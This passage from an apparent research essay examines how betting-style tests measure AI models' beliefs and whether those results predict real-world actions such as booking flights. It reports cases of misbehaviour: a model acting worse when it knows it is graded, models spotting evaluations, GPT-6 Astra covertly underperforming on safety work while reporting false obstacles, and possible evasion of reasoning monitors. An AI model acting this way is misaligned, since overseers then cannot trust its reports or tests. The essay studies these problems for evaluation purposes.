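| 80% | act | act | decline | decline |
| 95% | act | act | act | decline |

Frequencies are better for this check than repeating a claim in more documents. Repetition should strengthen a belief, but nobody can say what credence 50 repetitions should produce.

However, the tester controls only the evidence, which may not produce the intended belief. A model trained on text about a ferry that is on time 80% of the time might become nearly certain that it is always on time. If the model's switching points didn't match the table, the fault could lie in the training or in the test. Two easier versions of the test would help to locate it. One gives the probability in the prompt, as in Moon's check. The other gives the record of 100 sailings, and the model has to work out the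 probability. A model that fails when given the probability can't apply the stakes. A model that passes both versions and fails only after training probably hasn't learned the frequencies, or doesn't use them when it decides. Questions that never mention a bet, such as how much time to leave for a connecting train, could help tell these two explanations apart.

The training could also change how the model behaves in general. Che and colleagues found that training on hard questions made a model decline easy ones, and in Wu and colleagues' experiment, reactions to late buses affected answers about common misconceptions. The tester should test the model on lotteries with known odds and some ordinary facts before and after training, to check that it has not become more or less cautious. Training several copies, with the frequencies swapped between the ferries in some of them, would also help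 distinguish a belief about a ferry's punctuality from a preference for its name.

The tester would then ask each copy for its stated confidence in a separate conversation, and compare that confidence and the switching point with the frequency in the documents. If the stated confidence is 95% for all three ferries but the model switches at about 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, its choices are the better measure of belief. Stated confidence is the better measure if it is 60%, 80% and 95% but the model acts on every claim at every penalty.

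The same method can show whether the test responds to belief or to truth. A tester could train one copy of a model on documents in which the Danube passes through eight countries. If that copy acts on "eight" up to the same penalty at which a copy without that training acts on "ten", the switching point measures what the model believes. The tester would still have to check a map to find out which copy knows the answer.

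## Whether test results predict behaviour when consequences are real

A model that passes all the checks so far uses its beliefs when it plays for points. People who deploy models also want to know, for example, whether an assistant will book a non-refundable flight when it isn't sure that the traveller can enter the country without a visa. The claim "this traveller doesn't need a visa" can have four kinds of stakes.

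| Stakes | The model's situation | Cost of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Points | The prompt sets a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer | a lower score |
| Described harm | An invented user writes that a wrong answer will get them turned back at the border | none |
| Simulated action | The model books the flight in a copy of the booking system | none outside the copy |
| Real effects | The model books the flight in the live system | the fare and the trip |

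All four reach the model as text, and it may be unable to tell a good copy of the booking system from the live one. Its behaviour therefore depends on how it interprets the situation and on what its training has taught it to do in such situations. Points can stand in for consequences only if the choices the model makes for points predict the choices it makes when there are consequences.

Test results might predict the order of a model's switching points across claims without predicting their level. Suppose the model switches at lower stakes for bookings than for points, but the claims keep the same order. The tester can then measure the difference on some bookings and correct for it on others. This correction won't work if the order changes too. The level probably does change, since several models that were nearly neutral about small sums were more cautious about large ones.

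Some models may behave differently when they are offered points. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic researchers deliberately trained on badly made graded tasks. On tests that didn't involve grading or hacking, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to misbehave on the same requests by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. This model was an extreme case, but a tester who had offered it points would have learned little about how it treats ordinary users.

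### Belief, decision rule or another goal

When a model acts badly, it may hold a false belief, make the wrong choice despite a sound belief, or pursue something the tester left out of the payoffs. The cause matters for predicting how the model will act elsewhere, because a false belief about chess needn't affect its judgement about visas, while a bad decision rule could lead to bad choices on any subject.

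*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) presents evidence of a faulty decision rule. Twelve leading models played an analyst's assistant whose client asked questions such as whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. The model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. The models answered 24.5% of the time when given a sparse panel of market data and 37.6% of the time when given a full panel of real indicators. They still answered 36.8% of the time when Aggarwal replaced every figure on the full panel with one from another date, adjusted to be consistent with the other figures.

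The models behind these averages differed widely. The three Claude models went from 1.4% with the sparse panel to 40.3% with either the real or the invented one. Four models never answered, and three nearly always did.

In a separate run on 40 questions about share prices, the models answered 6.5% of the time with no data and 54.0% of the time with a full panel. Their stated probabilities hardly moved, averaging 4.7 points from 50% with no data and 7.7 points with the full panel. An instruction to decide first whether anyone could know the answer cut the answer rate with the full panel to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. So the models could recognise an unknowable question, but they usually didn't act on that judgement unless told to make it first.

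The size of the failure depends on what counts as answering, though. Aggarwal counted a reply of "52%" as a commitment. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% would reduce the 54.0% to 7.5%. The prompt set no payoffs, and telling a client "about 52%" isn't clearly worse than declining. A penalty of 3 for calling the direction wrongly would make guessing clearly worse, because a coin flip would then lose a point on average. The models' beliefs were also poor, since the probabilities they gave had an average squared error of 0.281, and saying 50% every time would have scored 0.250.

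*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) reports a failure that is more clearly one of belief. Models played a form of chess in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's "Regent". The king is the Regent at first, but each player can secretly transfer the role to another piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% probability of being the Regent, and only one of them was. Four other configurations were right in 14% to 50% of such captures, but each made only 8 to 24 of them.

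Captures are a biased sample, because the pieces a player can easily take are less likely to include the Regent. The Regent may also have been impossible to find. No method Joshi tried, including one with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat assigning equal probability to each of the opponent's pieces. The model's failure to locate the Regent is therefore understandable, but its high confidence was still unjustified.

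The chess games also show that an observer can easily read too much into an action. In 91 captures, the model had named at least two candidates for the Regent, and in 67 of them it took a piece it hadn't named. Taking a piece is usually worthwhile in chess whether or not it is the Regent, so a capture doesn't show where the model thinks the Regent is. In one game, the model put 70% and 20% probability on two squares, captured a piece on a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because the Regent happened to be there. Someone who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model knew where the Regent was.

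A model can also judge the risks correctly but act on another goal. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote scenes in which an object is in more danger than a person or an animal. In one, a healthy Labrador is standing in five centimetres of water when an e-book reader falls in. The model has to say which it would take out of the water first, knowing that the other will stay there for another minute. Four human raters chose the object in every scene. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its lowest reasoning effort, chose the person or animal in 31% of its responses, and Qwen3.5-27B did in 47%.

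The researchers then took eight scenes in which models often made this choice and asked the models about each risk separately before asking for a decision. With extended reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B judged the risk to the person or animal to be the smaller one every time, yet still dealt with it first in 57.81% of conversations. To find out why, the researchers inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning. A statement that living beings take priority over property raised the share of such choices by 19 to 38 percentage points in four models. A reminder of the actual risks shifted choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points.

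The same choice can come from a false belief. Jev 1.13, a model that outputs structured decisions instead of text, rated the object's risk as low in 39 of 64 conversations and chose the person or animal in all 39. It rated the object's risk as high in the other 25 and chose the object in 23 of them.

Choosing the dog may not be a mistake. Suppose leaving the dog in the water carries a 1% chance of harming it, while leaving the e-book reader carries a 90% chance of ruining it. If harming the dog is 100 times as bad as ruining the reader, the expected losses are 1 and 0.9, and the dog should come first. The scenes don't specify how bad each harm would be. An observer who assumed both were equally bad would wrongly infer that the model had overestimated the danger to the dog.

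Knowing where a failure lies still doesn't guarantee a good prediction. In Aggarwal's experiment with fabricated data, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 45.8% of the unknowable questions when it saw the full real panel, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 12.5%. In a second experiment, with smaller panels and questions about cryptocurrency, sport and the weather, Haiku answered none and Opus answered 86.1%. A tester who chose Opus as the more careful model after the first experiment would have chosen the wrong model for the second.

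### Asking a model what it would do

Asking a model how it will behave would take much less work than watching it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether asking works, using nine sets of behavioural tests and twelve model configurations. One set measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, separately for each academic subject. The models predicted such rates, and the researchers compared the predictions with what the models did.

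| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

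The models predicted how AI assistants generally behave with some accuracy, but could barely predict how their own behaviour differed from that of other assistants. For harmful behaviour, the rates they predicted from a description were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent.

This means that a tester can't replace the booking test by asking the assistant whether it would check the visa rules first. It doesn't count against stated confidence in the same way, because a confidence rating is about one answer the model has in front of it, whereas these predictions were about how often the model does something across many situations.

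Behaviour in one situation can also be a poor predictor of behaviour in another. Blandfort and Pawar also had another model write scenarios resembling the tests, then measured behaviour in those. The correlation with behaviour in the original tests was only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for one set about harmful actions by agents. Joshi found a similar problem with short screening tests. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable move and set of probabilities 89.3% of the time when it saw isolated positions, but only 60.9% in real games. For a second model, the figures were 53.6% and 12.4%.

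### Models that recognise tests or withhold effort

A test can closely resemble real work and still mislead if the model notices the difference. Fortune reported in October 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of this awareness than in GPT-6 Astra.

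How often a model mentions a test is a poor measure of how often it recognises one. The outside evaluator Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to Forkast, Apollo warned that GPT-5.6 Sol might be less aware of tests or might show it less. GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and Transformer reports that Apollo concluded this made its tests of the model less useful.

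A prompt that offers 1 point for a right answer and deducts 9 for a wrong one is obviously a test. It can still measure the model's credence if the model tries to maximise its score, but the result may not predict what the model will do for a user who never mentions points.

Models can also do less than they are able to, in tests and in ordinary work. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that when GPT-6 Astra helped with safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To investigate, they built pairs of coding tasks, with one version that looked like safety research and another that looked like research on making models more capable. The code in each pair did the same thing, and only the names, comments and documentation differed, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report.

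Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16% in the other, according to OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap shrank from 6 points to 5 when the researchers left out open refusals, and to 4.7 when they also left out cases where its written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 only when they left out every case in which the reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

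OpenAI found no evidence that Astra had a plan to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is that it was uneasy about tasks such as training a model to evade monitors, but didn't refuse them openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. In this case the experiment agreed with real use, at least in direction. Astra's reasoning contained a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of employees' everyday safety requests and 0.11% of their everyday capabilities requests.

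Suppose a model with this tendency has a credence of 0.95 in its answer to a question about evading monitors. It declines to answer when the penalty is 3, and the tester wrongly concludes that its credence is below 0.75. Reading its reasoning might not reveal the mistake. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra warns that the model could evade monitors that read its reasoning, although the evidence comes largely from tests in which it was told to do so.

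A better check is to put the same claim in a harmless setting, as OpenAI did with its code. Another is to make the model choose an answer and look for scores well below what guessing would produce. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses gets 25 right on average and has less than a 1% chance of getting fewer than 15. A model that gets only 10 right must recognise many of the right answers to avoid them. A more careful model could aim for 25, and this check would miss it. Correct answers and well-placed bets are therefore good evidence of knowledge, but poor results are much weaker evidence of ignorance.

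### What training for honesty can't guarantee

If developers could train a model to report its beliefs honestly, a tester wouldn't need to infer them from bets. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that one broad kind of training can't guarantee honest reports. The developers in their proof train a model by judging its answers, but also want honest answers about facts they can't observe. An honest model gives the answer it thinks most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator would think most probable.

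One of their examples is a model that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect. Suppose an engineer checks the labels and makes no mistakes during training. The honest model and the simulator then give the same labels and earn the same reward. They differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model labels it incorrect, while the simulator labels it correct because the engineer would.

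The main theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some situation outside it, and that the training method doesn't favour any one of the models that perform optimally in training. The method may then produce the simulator, because both it and the honest model are optimal on everything the evaluator judges, so the feedback doesn't favour the honest one. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the model can learn to predict those mistakes, any model that performs optimally is a simulator.

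The main theorem is about certainty, so it doesn't show how likely the simulator or the honest model is. It also doesn't cover methods that favour the honest model in some other way, such as through feedback based on the model's internal state. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question asks for the value of one variable, and that the model is never mistaken about what it observes directly.

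The theorems concern training, but a test with stakes can have the same ambiguity if a fallible person marks it. Suppose a model is almost sure that some code has a bug and 95% sure that the marker will pass it. At a penalty of 3, answering "correct" earns 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points on average. A model that tries to maximise its score will answer "correct" for a claim it believes is false, and its switching point will measure its confidence in the marker's verdict. The tester can reduce this problem by using claims that an event or a measurement will settle, and telling the model so.

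Friedl and colleagues also distinguish their problem from the design of auctions and scoring rules. Those methods take an agent's goals as given and make honesty the best strategy in a particular situation, so an auctioneer really has to hand over the object. Friedl and colleagues want a model that is honest even when it gains nothing by it. A test with stakes is closer to an auction. It can reveal a belief while the model is trying to win points, but it doesn't establish what the model will tell a user when there are no points to win.

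### A protocol for held-out decisions

A tester can check directly whether a points test predicts real decisions. Blandfort and Pawar's design is a good starting point. They tuned their prediction methods on one part of the data, fixed their main claims in advance, and then scored the predictions once on the rest. The steps for the booking assistant might be as follows.

1. Define the decision. Here it is whether the assistant books at once or checks the visa rules first. Record what a wrong booking and an unnecessary check would each cost.
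2. Collect decisions from real requests, but have a person approve each booking before it goes through. The assistant then works in the live setting, and travellers don't pay for its mistakes.
3. Divide the requests by destination, so that all those about one country are in the same part. Use one part to develop the predictions and lock the other away.
4. For the claim behind each request, measure the assistant's confidence and its switching point in separate conversations.
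5. Write down predictions for the locked part, again adding one source of information at a time and the switching points last. Start with how often the assistant usually books at once and what other models do. Decide in advance how large an improvement would justify the extra testing.
6. Open the locked part and score all the predictions once. Score predictions of what the assistant did separately from predictions of whether the claim was true, because switching points may help with only one of them.

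The tester should also repeat some requests to find out how predictable the assistant is. Suppose it makes the same choice in 82% of repeated pairs. If every decision is equally unstable, it makes its usual choice 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Even the best method would then predict only about 90% of single decisions on average, so 85% would be a good result.

Some of the repeats should change details that don't affect the right decision, and some should make the request look more like a test. If the assistant checks the visa rules more often when the request looks like a test, the points test will probably make it look more careful than it is.

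The tester will have to set aside new decisions and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. A check on GPT-5.6 Sol would have found almost no difference between safety and capabilities work, and that finding would not have held for GPT-6 Astra.
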